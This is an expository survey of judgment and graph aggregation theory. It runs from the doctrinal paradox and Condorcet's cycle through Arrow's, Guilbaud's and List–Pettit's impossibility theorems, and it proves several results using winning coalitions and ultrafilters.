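# Judgment and graph aggregation: which procedures can be anonymous, neutral and independent

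## The problem, the model and the axioms

Judgment aggregation is the study of how a group can combine its members' yes-or-no judgments on logically connected questions into one set of judgments. Courts, committees and expert panels face this task whenever the answer to one question limits the answers to another. Graph aggregation is the study of how to combine several people's graphs into one. Each person draws arrows between the same points, perhaps to rank candidates, sort objects into clusters or record which arguments attack which others. Both fields belong to social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions. Researchers in both ask which procedures can treat all people alike (anonymity), treat all questions alike (neutrality) and settle each question by the votes on that question alone (independence), while still returning a coherent result.

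### Three judges and a contract

The standard example comes from *The One and the Many*, by the legal scholars Kornhauser and Sager (1993). Three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. By law, the defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant's conduct breached it. The judges vote as follows.

| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
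|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 2 | no | yes | no |
| Judge 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

All three judges apply the law correctly, yet two find a valid contract, two find a breach, and two find no liability. Only Judge 3 accepts both premises and therefore finds liability.

The defendant is held liable if the court votes on the premises and applies the law to the results, but not if it votes directly on liability. Kornhauser and Sager call this conflict the doctrinal paradox. Each method has a good argument for it, since the direct vote respects the verdict each judge would have reached alone, while the premise vote gives the court reasons for its ruling. Kornhauser and Sager proposed that the judges discuss which method suits the case and then take a "metavote" on it.

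The philosopher Philip Pettit developed the example differently, and List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, formulated it as a mathematical problem. Suppose the court votes on every proposition, including the legal rule. All three judges accept the rule, so the court accepts four propositions: the contract was valid, there was a breach, the defendant is liable exactly when both of these hold, and the defendant is not liable. These cannot all be true, and this inconsistency is called the discursive dilemma. The dilemma does not depend on a distinction between premises and conclusions, and the group has more than two ways to resolve it, since the court could also keep its verdict of "not liable" and overturn the majority on one of the premises.

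Mongin (2012), in *The doctrinal paradox, the discursive dilemma, and logical aggregation theory*, insists on keeping the two problems apart and thinks that something was lost in moving from the first to the second. Judges may not vote on the law the way they vote on the facts, and the rule that ties the issues to the verdict may be a command rather than a proposition. But most of the general theory grew out of the discursive dilemma, which is easier to work with because the propositions don't have to be sorted into premises and conclusions first.

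### Propositions and graphs as strings of 1s and 0s

An *agenda* is the set of propositions that the group has to decide, including the negation of each. The legal rule is a fixed background constraint, so the court's agenda has six members: "valid", "breach", "liable" and their negations. A *judgment set* contains the agenda propositions that a person or a group accepts. It is consistent if its members can all be true together, and complete if, for every proposition on the agenda, it contains the proposition or its negation. Judge 1's judgment set is "valid", "not breach", "not liable". A *profile* lists one judgment set for each individual, and an *aggregation rule* is a function that assigns a collective judgment set to every permitted profile.

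A complete and consistent judgment set contains a yes or no answer to each question, so a string of 1s and 0s can represent it, with one position per question. The judges submit 100, 010 and 111, with the questions in the order valid, breach, liable. The *feasible set* contains the strings that the constraints permit, which here are 000, 100, 010 and 111. Majority voting returns 110, which is not in the feasible set.

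Translating an agenda into a set of feasible 0-1 strings loses a little information. List and Puppe (2007), in *Judgment aggregation*, give the example of two agendas, one built on "a" and "a or b", the other on "a and b" and "if a then b". Both have the feasible set {11, 01, 00}, but the first contains a simple proposition and the second only compound ones. Anyone who wants to give simple propositions priority therefore needs the agenda as well as the strings.

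Graphs fit the same framework. In *Graph Aggregation* (Endriss and Grandi, 2016), each individual submits a graph on the same fixed set of vertices. An edge is an ordered pair (x, y), drawn as an arrow from x to y. It may mean that x is at least as good as y, that x and y share a cluster, or that argument x attacks argument y. Each possible edge is one yes-or-no issue. Three vertices give nine ordered pairs, counting the loops from a vertex to itself, and so 2⁹ = 512 different graphs. In the order xx, xy, xz, yx, yy, yz, zx, zy, zz, the graph whose only edge is (x, y) is the string 010000000. The graphs with a given property form a feasible set. For example, a graph is transitive if, whenever it has arrows from x to y and from y to z, it also has one from x to z, and 171 of the 512 graphs are transitive.

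Aggregation can destroy such a property. Take one graph with the single edge (x, y) and another with the single edge (y, z). Both are transitive, because neither has two consecutive edges. Their union, which keeps every edge that appears in at least one of them, contains (x, y) and (y, z) but not (x, z), so it is not transitive.

The same failure as in the contract case can occur with graphs. Let the three positions of the string stand for the edges (x, y), (y, z) and (x, z), and leave out every other edge. The judges' strings 100, 010 and 111 then describe transitive graphs, but the majority string 110 does not, because it includes (x, y) and (y, z) without (x, z). The two feasible sets differ (011 is a transitive graph but not a lawful ruling), but neither contains 110. *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (Grandi 2014) covers all such failures with one definition,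 in which a paradox consists of a rule, a profile and a constraint such that every individual satisfies the constraint and the outcome does not.

### The axioms

In this literature, axioms are properties that one might want an aggregation rule to have. They refer to items, which are either propositions on the agenda or possible edges.

A procedure is *anonymous* if permuting the individuals never changes the outcome. Majority voting is anonymous because only the number of votes matters, but a procedure that gives a committee's chair a veto is not.

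Under *independence*, the collective decision on an item depends only on who accepts that item. Majority voting on each proposition also satisfies this axiom, but the premise method does not. In the contract case, only Judge 3 accepts "liable", and the premise method finds the defendant liable. If Judge 3 votes the same way but the other two judges vote no on everything, still only Judge 3 accepts "liable", but neither premise has a majority, so the method finds the defendant not liable. Independence is the most disputed of the axioms because it lets a group vote item by item, which some value and others criticize.

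*Neutrality* means that if exactly the same people accept two items, the group accepts both or neither. A court that requires two of three votes for each premise but all three for liability is not neutral. If Judges 1 and 2 vote yes on every item and Judge 3 votes no on every item, then "valid", "breach" and "liable" have the same supporters, but the court accepts only the first two.

*Systematicity* combines independence and neutrality, with negations counted as items. A rule is systematic if, whenever the people who accept p in one profile are exactly those who accept q in the same or another profile, the group accepts p in the first profile if and only if it accepts q in the second. Majority voting is systematic because it applies the same majority test to every item in every profile.

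Under *unanimity*, the group accepts any item that everyone accepts. The premise method violates this axiom. List and Pettit describe three employees who must decide whether to give up a pay rise for a safety device. Each will agree only if the danger is serious, the device effective and the loss bearable, and each doubts a different one of these premises. Every premise therefore gets two votes out of three, so under the premise method the group accepts a sacrifice that all three reject. List and Puppe use a weaker version of unanimity, which applies only when everyone submits the same judgment set, and which the premise method satisfies. Endriss, Grandi and Porello (2014) note in *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* that the two versions coincide for independent rules.

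*Groundedness*, the counterpart for rejection, requires that the group not accept an item that nobody accepts. A rule that takes the union of (x, y) and (y, z) and adds the edges needed for transitivity is not grounded, because it accepts (x, z), which nobody accepted.

*Monotonicity* means that extra support for an accepted item never causes its rejection. The minority rule, which always returns the opposite of the majority's answer, violates this axiom because it accepts an item with one supporter out of three but rejects it when a second person supports it. As *Equilibrium Refinement through Negotiation in Binary Voting* (2014) points out, this rule is anonymous, neutral and independent, so those three axioms alone do not guarantee a sensible procedure.

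The last requirement is *collective rationality* with respect to a property, which means that the outcome has the property whenever every individual input has it. The union rule is collectively rational with respect to reflexivity (every vertex has a loop) but, as the two-edge example showed, not with respect to transitivity. Some authors build the requirement into the definition of a rule, so that its inputs and outputs must be feasible strings. Endriss and Grandi define a rule on all profiles of graphs and treat collective rationality as a separate requirement.

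Whether a rule satisfies an axiom can depend on the domain. *Binary Aggregation with Integrity Constraints*, by Grandi and Endriss, gives an example in which a yes on issue 2 implies a yes on issue 1. The rule decides issue 1 by majority, and accepts issue 2 only if it has a majority and the group has accepted issue 1. This rule is not independent on all conceivable profiles, but it is on the permitted ones, because everyone who supports issue 2 also supports issue 1 and the extra condition never changes the outcome.

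### Quota rules, dictatorships and oligarchies

A *quota rule* accepts an item when the number of its supporters reaches a fixed threshold, which may differ from item to item. The rule is uniform if every item has the same threshold. With n individuals, a uniform threshold of 1 gives the union rule, a threshold of n the intersection rule, and the smallest whole number above n/2 the majority rule. Thresholds of 0 and n + 1 give the trivial rules, which accept every item and no item, respectively, whatever the votes.

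Quota rules are exactly the rules that are anonymous, independent and monotonic. Endriss and Grandi adapt this result from Dietrich and List's work on judgments and prove it for graphs in a few lines. Independence means that the decision on an edge depends only on which people include it, and anonymity then means that only their number counts. Monotonicity means that if some number of supporters is enough, any larger number is too, so the smallest sufficient number is the quota. Adding neutrality between edges makes the quota the same for every edge, and adding unanimity and groundedness excludes the two trivial rules.

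A *dictatorship* always returns the input of one fixed individual. An *oligarchy* accepts an item exactly when all members of one fixed group accept it, so each member can veto any item. A dictatorship is an oligarchy of one person, and the intersection rule is the oligarchy of everyone. Here is what these rules return for the strings 100, 010 and 111, first for three graphs over the edges (x, y), (y, z) and (x, z), then for the three judges, applying each rule separately to the six propositions on the agenda.

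| Rule | Collective graph | Collective judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Quota 1 (union) | all three edges | all six propositions, so three contradictions |
| Quota 2 (majority) | (x, y) and (y, z), not transitive | valid, breach, not liable |
| Quota 3 (intersection) | no edges | nothing accepted |
| Dictatorship of the first individual | (x, y) | valid, no breach, not liable |
| Oligarchy of the first and third | (x, y) | valid; breach and liability left open |

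The right-hand column confirms Mongin's expectation in *Judgment Aggregation* (2018) that low quotas tend to produce inconsistency and high quotas incompleteness. The left-hand column has no gaps. Even the intersection rule returns a definite graph, the one without edges.

### When a "no" is an item and when it is not

The columns differ because a proposition and its negation are both items on an agenda, whereas an absent edge is not an item. This difference is easy to miss when moving a theorem from one model to the other.

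For graphs, the intersection rule includes an edge in the collective graph if every individual has it and excludes it otherwise. It treats all edges alike, so it is neutral in Endriss and Grandi's sense, which compares edges only with edges. The same rule can be applied to the court by writing 1 for a question if all three judges say yes and 0 otherwise, and reading each 0 as acceptance of the negation. "Valid" then needs three votes and "not valid" needs one, so in the contract case Judge 2 alone would overrule two colleagues on the validity of the contract. The rule still treats the three questions alike, but it favours the negative answer to each, so it is not systematic.

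For judgments, "accept only what all accept" can also be read as requiring unanimity for negations. This rule is systematic, and List and Pettit count it among the procedures that meet their conditions. But whenever the judges split on a proposition, the rule accepts neither the proposition nor its negation, so the outcome is incomplete. Mongin's 2012 paper distinguishes judging that something is not so from not judging that it is so, and a string with one position per question cannot represent the difference. Grandi represents it by giving each negation its own position. In the order valid, not valid, breach, not breach, liable, not liable, Judge 1 submits 100101 and Judge 3 submits 101010. The oligarchy of these two judges returns 100000, where each pair 00 marks an open question.

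For the same reason, graph aggregation needs groundedness as a separate axiom. In judgment aggregation, if nobody accepts "liable" and all judgment sets are complete, then everybody accepts "not liable", so unanimity and consistency already keep "liable" out. But unanimity about edges does not exclude an edge that nobody drew.

Grandi and Endriss state two senses of neutrality as separate axioms for strings. Issue-neutrality, the familiar one, requires that if each person answers two issues the same way, the group does too. Domain-neutrality requires that if each person answers two issues in opposite ways, the group does too. *Social Choice Methods for Database Aggregation* (2019) calls the corresponding axioms on databases positive and negative neutrality.

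The two together are far more restrictive than either alone. Suppose a uniform quota rule has quota q and n voters, and each voter supports exactly one of two issues, so that the first has k supporters and the second n − k. Domain-neutrality requires exactly one of the issues to reach the quota. Setting k = q gives n − q < q, and setting k = q − 1 gives n − q + 1 ≥ q. Only q = (n + 1)/2 satisfies both inequalities. This quota gives the majority rule and is a whole number only when n is odd.

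The same conclusion follows from looking at propositions. Endriss and colleagues apply one quota to every proposition and every negation, and observe that for an odd group only the majority rule then always accepts exactly one of each pair. Neutrality alone does not lead to this conclusion, because it compares propositions within a single profile, where a proposition and its negation never have the same supporters if everyone's judgments are complete and consistent. Systematicity compares propositions across profiles. If Judge 3 is the only supporter of "liable" in one case and the only supporter of "not liable" in the next, the rule must accept "liable" in the first case if and only if it accepts "not liable" in the second.

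## Arrow's theorem and winning coalitions, 1951 to 1986

The failure in the contract case has an older counterpart in elections. In a 1785 essay, the French mathematician and philosopher the Marquis de Condorcet showed that majority voting can turn consistent individual rankings into a cycle, even with only three voters and three alternatives.

| | Ranking, best first | x above y? | y above z? | x above z? |
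|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | x, y, z | yes | yes | yes |
| Voter 2 | y, z, x | no | yes | no |
| Voter 3 | z, x, y | yes | no | no |
| Majority | none | yes | yes | no |

One majority puts x above y, another puts y above z, and a third puts z above x. Written as strings, the votes are 111, 010 and 100, the same three that the judges submitted, so the majority result is again 110. Six of the eight possible strings are feasible for strict rankings, more than for the court, but 110 is infeasible for both.

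The French mathematician Guilbaud (1952), in *Theories of the General Interest and the Logical Problem of Aggregation*, named this outcome the Condorcet effect and worked out when it occurs. With three voters, it occurs only when their rankings are three different rotations of one another, as in the table, which happens in 12 of the 216 possible profiles. In larger groups, it can occur even with clear majorities. In Guilbaud's version of Condorcet's example, sixty voters prefer A to B by 33 to 27, B to C by 42 to 18, and C to A by 35 to 25.

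### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any other rule could do better. He published his answer in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950) and in his book *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951).

Suppose that a finite group ranks at least three alternatives. Each person submits a weak order, which is a ranking that may contain ties. Formally, the relation "at least as good as" is reflexive, transitive and complete, where completeness means that of any two alternatives at least one is as good as the other. For every possible profile of weak orders, the rule must return a weak order. Arrow's two further conditions, in the form given by Eastaugh (2023), in *Arrow's theorem, ultrafilters, and reverse mathematics*, are these:

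- if everyone strictly prefers x to y, the group strictly prefers x to y;
- the group's ranking of x and y depends only on how the individuals rank x and y.

Arrow proved that every such rule has a dictator, a person whose strict preference for any x over any y always becomes the group's preference. The theorem requires at least three alternatives, because with only two, majority voting meets all the conditions if the group treats a tied vote as indifference.

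Arrow's dictator does not necessarily decide everything. For example, a rule that follows person 1's ranking and uses person 2's ranking to break person 1's ties satisfies Arrow's conditions. Person 1 is the dictator, but the outcome differs from person 1's ranking whenever person 2's ranking breaks a tie.

Endriss and Grandi state a version for graphs in which the dictator does decide everything. The rule must be unanimous, grounded and independent edge by edge, where the edge (x, y) means that x is at least as good as y. The tie-breaking rule fails this stricter independence. If person 1 strictly prefers x to y and person 2 strictly prefers y to x, only person 1 supports the edge (x, y), and the group accepts it. If person 1 becomes indifferent, still only person 1 supports that edge, but the group now rejects it.

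### From independence to winning coalitions

Much of the later work uses the usual proof of Arrow's theorem as a template. The proof begins with independence, under which a list of winning coalitions completely describes the rule for each item. A coalition is any set of individuals, and it is winning for an item if the group accepts the item when exactly its members support it.

The other axioms become conditions on these lists. Unanimity puts the whole group on every list, and groundedness keeps the empty coalition off all of them. Under monotonicity, a winning coalition still wins after it gains members. Under neutrality, all items have the same list. For majority voting among three people, the list is {1, 2}, {1, 3}, {2, 3} and {1, 2, 3}.

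A non-empty family of coalitions is a *filter* if it leaves out the empty coalition, contains the overlap of any two coalitions in the family, and contains every coalition that includes a coalition in the family. A filter is an *ultrafilter* if, for every coalition C, it contains either C or the complement of C (everyone outside C).

**If the winning coalitions are the same for every item and form a filter, a finite group has an oligarchy.** A finite group has only finitely many winning coalitions, and the intersection of any two of them wins, so the intersection C of all of them also wins. C is not empty, because the empty coalition never wins. Every winning coalition includes C, and every coalition that includes C wins, so the group accepts an item exactly when all members of C accept it.

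**If one ultrafilter serves all items, a finite group has a dictator.** An ultrafilter is a filter, so there is again a smallest winning coalition C. Suppose C has two or more members, and let i be one of them. By the extra condition, either {i} or everyone except i wins. {i} cannot win, because it is smaller than C. If everyone except i wins, then the overlap of that coalition with C also wins, but this is C without i, which is smaller than C and so cannot win. C therefore has a single member, and the group accepts an item exactly when this person does.

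With three people, the winning coalitions under majority rule meet the extra condition, since the larger of any coalition and its complement wins. But they do not form a filter, because {1, 2} and {1, 3} win and their overlap {1} loses.

### Why rankings lead to a dictator

The remaining task is to show that weak orders force the winning coalitions to form an ultrafilter. Arrow did not assume neutrality, so the first step is to prove that all edges have the same winning coalitions. Suppose C wins for the edge (x, y). Let the members of C rank the alternatives in the order x, y, z and everyone else in the order y, z, x. The group accepts (x, y) because C supports it, and (y, z) because everyone does. By transitivity it must accept (x, z), which only the members of C support, so C wins for (x, z) too. A few more steps of this sort show that C wins for every edge between different alternatives.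 Social choice theorists call this contagion, and Endriss and Grandi point out that it amounts to deriving neutrality from transitivity.

Transitivity also takes care of overlaps. Let C and D be winning coalitions, and consider this profile.

| Individuals | Ranking |
|---|---|
| in both C and D | x, y, z |
| in C only | z, x, y |
| in D only | y, z, x |
| in neither | z, y, x |

Suppose C and D are winning coalitions, C supports (x, y) and D supports (y, z). The group accepts both edges, so it must also accept (x, z). Only the people in both coalitions support (x, z), so the overlap of C and D must also win. Condorcet's profile is the case where C = {1, 3} and D = {1, 2}. Majority voting produces a cycle there because the two coalitions win but their overlap does not.

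The last condition, that C or its complement wins, follows from completeness. If the members of C rank x above y and everyone else ranks y above x, the group has to accept at least one of the edges (x, y) and (y, x). The superset condition follows from the others. If C won and a coalition D containing C lost, the complement of D would win. That complement shares no members with C, so the empty coalition would also have to win, which is a contradiction. The winning coalitions therefore form an ultrafilter, and a finite group has a dictator.

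### Infinitely many voters

Both lemmas depend on the group being finite. If the voters are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on without end, and a coalition wins exactly when it leaves out only finitely many of them, the winning coalitions form a filter. But for each voter, the coalition of everyone else wins, so no voter belongs to every winning coalition and there is no oligarchy. Using the axiom of choice, which allows infinitely many arbitrary selections at once, one can enlarge this filter to an ultrafilter in which no finite coalition wins. The corresponding rule satisfies Arrow's conditions and has no dictator.

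Fishburn published this possibility theorem in 1970, although Eastaugh reports that Julian Blau apparently knew the result by 1960. Kirman and Sondermann (1972) explained it using decisive coalitions, whose members can impose any strict preference they share. They showed that under Arrow's conditions the decisive coalitions form an ultrafilter, whatever the size of the group. The rule has a dictator if and only if the ultrafilter is *principal*, meaning that it consists of all coalitions containing one particular person. In a finite group every ultrafilter is principal, so Arrow's theorem follows.

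These rules are not anonymous, even though they have no dictator. When all the even-numbered voters prefer one option and all the odd-numbered voters prefer another, the same group always wins. If voter 1 then swaps rankings with voter 2, voter 3 with voter 4, and so on, the outcome is reversed. Only a reshuffle of finitely many voters is certain to leave the outcome unchanged.

No one can write such a rule down. Eastaugh explains that Fishburn's theorem is equivalent to the statement that every infinite set has a non-principal ultrafilter, which the standard axioms of set theory cannot prove without the axiom of choice. In the 1990s Mihara studied a society with one voter for each natural number, in which only computable sets count as coalitions. An algorithm for any non-dictatorial rule in that society would solve the halting problem of deciding whether a given computer program ever stops,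 which no algorithm can do.

Herzberg and Eckert (2012) are among those who brought ultrafilters to judgment aggregation. Suppose the agenda is finite and the group accepts a proposition exactly when its supporters form a winning coalition, meaning one in the ultrafilter. Of any coalition and its complement, exactly one wins, so the group accepts exactly one of each proposition and its negation. Because the agenda is finite, the people who support every accepted proposition also form a winning coalition, which cannot be empty. Each of them accepts exactly what the group accepts, so the group's judgments are consistent. On any finite agenda, an infinite group can therefore have a systematic rule without a dictator, although in each profile the outcome coincides with the judgments of some individuals.

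### Gibbard's oligarchies

One can also weaken the requirements on the collective ranking instead of enlarging the group. The philosopher Frederic Schick questioned whether a group's indifference has to be transitive. Individual indifference often isn't, since someone may see no difference between neighbouring shades of grey and still prefer the lightest to the darkest. Allan Gibbard worked out the consequences in a 1969 paper, published much later as Gibbard (2014), *Intransitive social indifference and the Arrow dilemma*. If the group's strict preference must be transitive but its indifference need not be, and Arrow's other conditions stay in place, the rule is what Gibbard calls a liberum veto oligarchy, after the right of a single deputy to block the old Polish parliament. When the oligarchs agree on a strict preference, the group adopts it. When they are divided, the group is indifferent.

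The filter lemma explains why. Strict preference is still transitive, so the arguments from contagion and overlaps hold for it, and a similar profile shows that a winning coalition still wins when it gains members. The argument from completeness fails, because if C strictly prefers x to y and everyone else strictly prefers y to x, the group may rank x and y as tied, and then neither side wins. The winning coalitions therefore form a filter, which gives an oligarchy.

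Suppose there are two oligarchs, one with the ranking x, y, z and the other with z, x, y. Both put x above y, so the group strictly prefers x to y. They disagree about how z compares with x and with y, so the group is indifferent between z and each of them, even though it prefers x to y.

The oligarchy may include everyone, and then the rule is anonymous, neutral and independent. But a single dissenter turns any strict preference into a tie, and a large electorate will nearly always have one. Gibbard considered the result "as embarrassing as Arrow's". In a companion paper, *Social Choice and the Arrow Conditions* (2014), he traced the problem mainly to independence combined with "fixity", the requirement that a single social preference relation determine the choice, whichever alternatives are available.

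### From preferences to yes-or-no questions

The definition of a winning coalition does not refer to preferences. Guilbaud saw this within a year of Arrow's book. He described an opinion as a column of yes and no answers to any list of questions, and a logical connection between questions as a ban on certain patterns of answers. He assumed that the group applies the same rule to every question, and asked which rules never produce a banned pattern, whichever patterns are banned.

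Guilbaud began with bans that involve only two questions. If a yes to the first implies a yes to the second, everyone who supports the first also supports the second, so a winning coalition must still win when more members join it. If the second question is the negation of the first, then for every coalition, either it or its complement must win, but not both. Guilbaud called every rule that meets these requirements a majority rule in the broad sense, and showed that there are more of them than one might expect. In one of his examples, a committee has seven members, A to G, and a coalition wins if it contains one of the trios ABC, ADE, AFG, BDF, BEG, CDG and CEF. Each member belongs to three trios and each pair of members to one, so nobody is privileged, but the rule is not anonymous because ABC wins and ABD does not.

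Bans that involve three questions eliminate these rules. Suppose that three questions cannot all have the answer yes. Let A, B and C say yes to the first, A, D and E to the second, and B, D and F to the third. If each of these groups is a winning coalition, the committee says yes to all three questions, although no member does. To prevent this, any three winning coalitions must have a member in common. It follows that the overlap of two winning coalitions U and V must also win. Otherwise the people outside the overlap would form a winning coalition, and nobody would belong to that coalition, U and V at once. By repeating this argument, Guilbaud arrived at a single person who wins alone.

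Eckert and Monjardet (2009), in *Guilbaud's Theorem*, restate the result in modern terms: with at least three questions, a systematic rule returns a feasible string for every possible feasible set if and only if it is dictatorial. They regard the proof as the first use of ultrafilters in social choice theory. Guilbaud did not use the word in the proof, and later explained that he found the allusion "too pompous" for a finite problem. List (2009), in *The theory of judgment aggregation*, counts Guilbaud among the field's "informal precursors", which seems a little ungenerous because he had a theorem and most of a proof. Guilbaud's paper had few readers, even after an abridged English translation came out in 1966.

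The main limitation of Guilbaud's theorem is that it requires one rule to handle all logical connections at once. A court only needs a rule that works for the questions before it, and the theorem does not exclude a good one. Guilbaud named relaxing the theorem's requirement as the next problem to work on. He had already shown that majority voting gives consistent results when all preferences follow a common objective order, as they might when a committee chooses the size of a budget.

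In *On the Theory of Aggregation* (1975), Robert Wilson fixed the feasible set in advance. Dokow and Holzman, in *Aggregation of binary evaluations* (2010), credit him with the general framework of yes-or-no issues and a set of permitted strings. Wilson wanted to show that Arrow's theorem extends to attributes other than preferences, so he restated Arrow's conditions as independence for each issue and unanimity. In this framework, Arrow's theorem for strict rankings of three alternatives concerns one feasible set, the six three-digit strings other than 110 and 001. One yes-or-no question per pair of alternatives cannot represent a tie.

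Ariel Rubinstein and Peter Fishburn's *Algebraic Aggregation Theory* (1986) extended this work by allowing answers from any field, a number system with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, so that answers could be real numbers as well as 0s and 1s. It also suggested new applications, such as combining several experts' classifications of the same plants.

In a simple budget, each person proposes a figure for rent, a figure for wages and their total. The group combines the rent figures by a function f, the wage figures by g and the totals by h. If a lists everyone's rent figures and b everyone's wage figures, the collective budget adds up only if h(a + b) = f(a) + g(b). When everyone proposes zero for wages, unanimity gives g(b) = 0, so h and f are the same function. By the same argument, so are h and g, and neutrality again follows without being assumed. The common function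 must satisfy h(a + b) = h(a) + h(b), as the ordinary average does. A group can therefore have an anonymous, neutral and independent rule for combining numbers under a constraint of this form.

Averaging can violate other constraints. Guilbaud recalled that the economist Cournot had objected to the statistician Quetelet's "average man" on the grounds that averaging the sides of right triangles need not give a right triangle. For example, the triangles with sides 3, 4, 5 and 5, 12, 13 average to 4, 8, 9, which is not a right triangle because 16 + 64 is 80, not 81.

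Wilson, Rubinstein and Fishburn did not give an exact test for when a feasible set of yes-or-no answers allows only dictatorships as unanimous and independent rules. The intersection rule answers yes to a question only when every voter does, and no otherwise. On the court's feasible set it always returns a permitted string, so the court has at least one unanimous and independent rule without a dictator. On strict rankings the same rule fails, since 101 and 011 are both permitted and the rule turns them into 001, a cycle. Arrow's theorem shows that every other unanimous and independent rule without a dictator also fails on rankings. Dokow and Holzman later focused on which feasible sets behave like the rankings.

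## The theorem of List and Pettit, 2002

Fifty years after Guilbaud, List and Pettit proved an impossibility theorem that needs only one logical connection, the "and" in the court's rule. Mongin notes in the 2012 survey that they did not know Guilbaud's work.

Their group has at least two members. The agenda contains two atomic propositions, P and Q, which have no logical parts, together with "P and Q" and the negations of all three. It may contain other propositions too. In the contract case, P is "valid", Q is "breach", and "P and Q" takes the place of the verdict. List and Pettit impose four conditions:

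- the rule works for every profile of complete and consistent judgment sets;
- the collective judgment set is always complete, consistent and deductively closed, meaning that it contains every agenda proposition that follows from its members;
- the rule is anonymous;
- the rule is systematic.

No rule meets all four.

List and Pettit state deductive closure separately because their definition of consistency only forbids accepting a proposition together with its own negation. By that definition, it is consistent to accept P, "if P then Q" and "not Q". If consistency instead means that all the accepted propositions can be true together, closure follows from consistency and completeness. A group that failed to accept a consequence of its judgments would have to accept the negation of that consequence, and then its judgments could not all be true.

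### The proof

Systematicity means that the group's decision on a proposition depends only on which people accept it, and that the same rule applies to every proposition. Anonymity means that only the number of people who accept it matters. We call a number k winning if the group accepts every proposition with exactly k supporters, and losing if it accepts none of them.

If k of the n people accept P, the other n − k accept "not P". The group must accept exactly one of the two, so exactly one of the numbers k and n − k is winning. For three people, this leaves four rules. All of them fail in the contract case, where P and Q have two supporters each and "P and Q" has one.

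| Winning numbers | Rule | Collective judgments in the contract case |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | majority | P, Q, not "P and Q" |
| 0 and 1 | minority | not P, not Q, "P and Q" |
| 1 and 3 | any odd number | not P, not Q, "P and Q" |
| 0 and 2 | any even number | P, Q, not "P and Q" |

Larger groups have many more candidates, but simple profiles exclude nearly all of them. Suppose 0 were winning, so that n would be losing. If everyone accepts Q and rejects P, nobody accepts "P and Q", so the group accepts it. But everyone accepts Q, so the group rejects Q, even though Q follows from "P and Q". This is a contradiction, so 0 is losing.

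Now suppose that some k from 1 up to n/2 were winning. We can then choose two separate groups of k people, where one group accepts only P, the other accepts only Q, and everyone else rejects both. The collective judgment set contains both P and Q, because each has k supporters. It also contains the negation of "P and Q", because nobody supports "P and Q" and 0 is losing. This is another contradiction, so no number up to n/2 is winning.

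Only majority voting remains. If n is even, a proposition can have exactly n/2 supporters. Its negation then also has n/2, so the group accepts neither, which violates completeness. If n is 3, majority voting fails in the contract case. For larger odd groups, add people to the court in pairs, one of whom accepts both P and Q while the other rejects both. Each pair adds one supporter to P, one to Q and one to the negation of "P and Q", so all three keep their majorities.

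The axioms thus lead to majority voting, which the logical link between the propositions then rules out. With a single yes-or-no question, majority voting satisfies the axioms. The mathematician Kenneth May proved in 1952 that majority voting is the only rule for choosing between two alternatives that treats the voters alike, treats the alternatives alike and responds to every change of vote that could break a tie.

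The published proof, by List, is shorter. Following a suggestion by Marek Kaminski, it uses only the last profile for odd groups. P, Q and the negation of "P and Q" have equally many supporters there, so the group accepts all three or none. Accepting all three is inconsistent. If the group accepts none, it must accept "P and Q" by completeness while rejecting P, which is also inconsistent.

The theorem needs each of its conditions. A dictatorship violates only anonymity, and the premise method violates only systematicity in odd-sized groups. Accepting only what everyone accepts violates only completeness. Majority voting meets all the other conditions in odd-sized groups if the rule needs to handle only certain profiles, such as those in which opinions line up from left to right.

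### Comparison with Arrow's theorem

In 2004, List and Pettit asked whether their theorem was Arrow's theorem in another form, and concluded that neither is a straightforward corollary of the other. Treating each complete judgment set as an alternative does not by itself turn judgments into preferences, because a judge's vote reveals only the top of that judge's ranking.

When the judges do have full rankings, one of the two paradoxes can occur without the other. Suppose the judges in the contract case rank the four possible pairs of findings on validity and breach as follows, from best to worst.

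| | Ranking of findings (valid?, breach?) |
|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes–no, no–yes, yes–yes, no–no |
| Judge 2 | no–yes, yes–yes, yes–no, no–no |
| Judge 3 | yes–yes, no–yes, yes–no, no–no |

Majority voting on the separate questions again gives an inconsistent result, but pairwise votes between whole sets of findings produce no cycle, and no–yes defeats every other option. List and Pettit also construct the opposite case, in which the pairwise votes produce a cycle but the majorities on the separate questions are consistent.

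Translating preferences into judgments works better, since each comparison of two alternatives is a yes-or-no question, as in Condorcet's example. List and Pettit prove that when voters strictly rank at least three alternatives, no anonymous rule always returns a strict ranking while deciding every pair of alternatives by the same function of the votes on that pair. For odd groups, the proof starts from Condorcet's profile and adds pairs of voters with opposite rankings. In the resulting profile, "x above y", "y above z" and "z above x" have equally many supporters, so the rule must accept all three or reject all three, and either result is a cycle.

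Arrow's theorem is stronger in three ways. It allows ties, excludes only dictators instead of requiring anonymity, and does not assume that every pair of alternatives gets the same treatment. But it requires the group to follow unanimous preferences, and List and Pettit found it striking that the theorem about strict rankings has no such condition. Porello (2010), in *Ranking judgments in Arrow's setting*, later derived their ranking theorem as a corollary of Arrow's. Such a derivation is possible because, if all pairs get the same treatment, the group either always follows unanimous preferences or always reverses them. If it follows them, Arrow's theorem yields a dictator, contradicting anonymity. If it reverses them, the same argument applies to the rule obtained by turning every collective ranking upside down.

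List and Pettit also offer an explanation of the paradox, based on an observation by the mathematician Donald Saari. Imagine a court in which two judges find both a valid contract and a breach but no liability, while the third finds neither and yet holds the defendant liable. All three judges are incoherent, but the totals for every question are the same as in the contract case. The result of an anonymous and independent rule depends only on these totals, so it must be the same for both courts. Saari took this as a reason to reject independence. List and Pettit leave open whether it counts against the axiom or merely explains why the paradox occurs. It can't be the whole explanation, though, because theorems that don't assume anonymity still rule out everything except dictatorships.

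### Weaker axioms and larger agendas

Systematicity is the most questionable condition in the theorem. Mongin (2008), in *Factoring out the impossibility of logical aggregation*, gives the example of two people who disagree about whether to balance the budget and whether to legalize marijuana. If the first person gives the same answer, yes or no, to both questions and prevails on the budget, systematicity requires that person to prevail on marijuana too, although the questions are unrelated. Independence alone does not require this.

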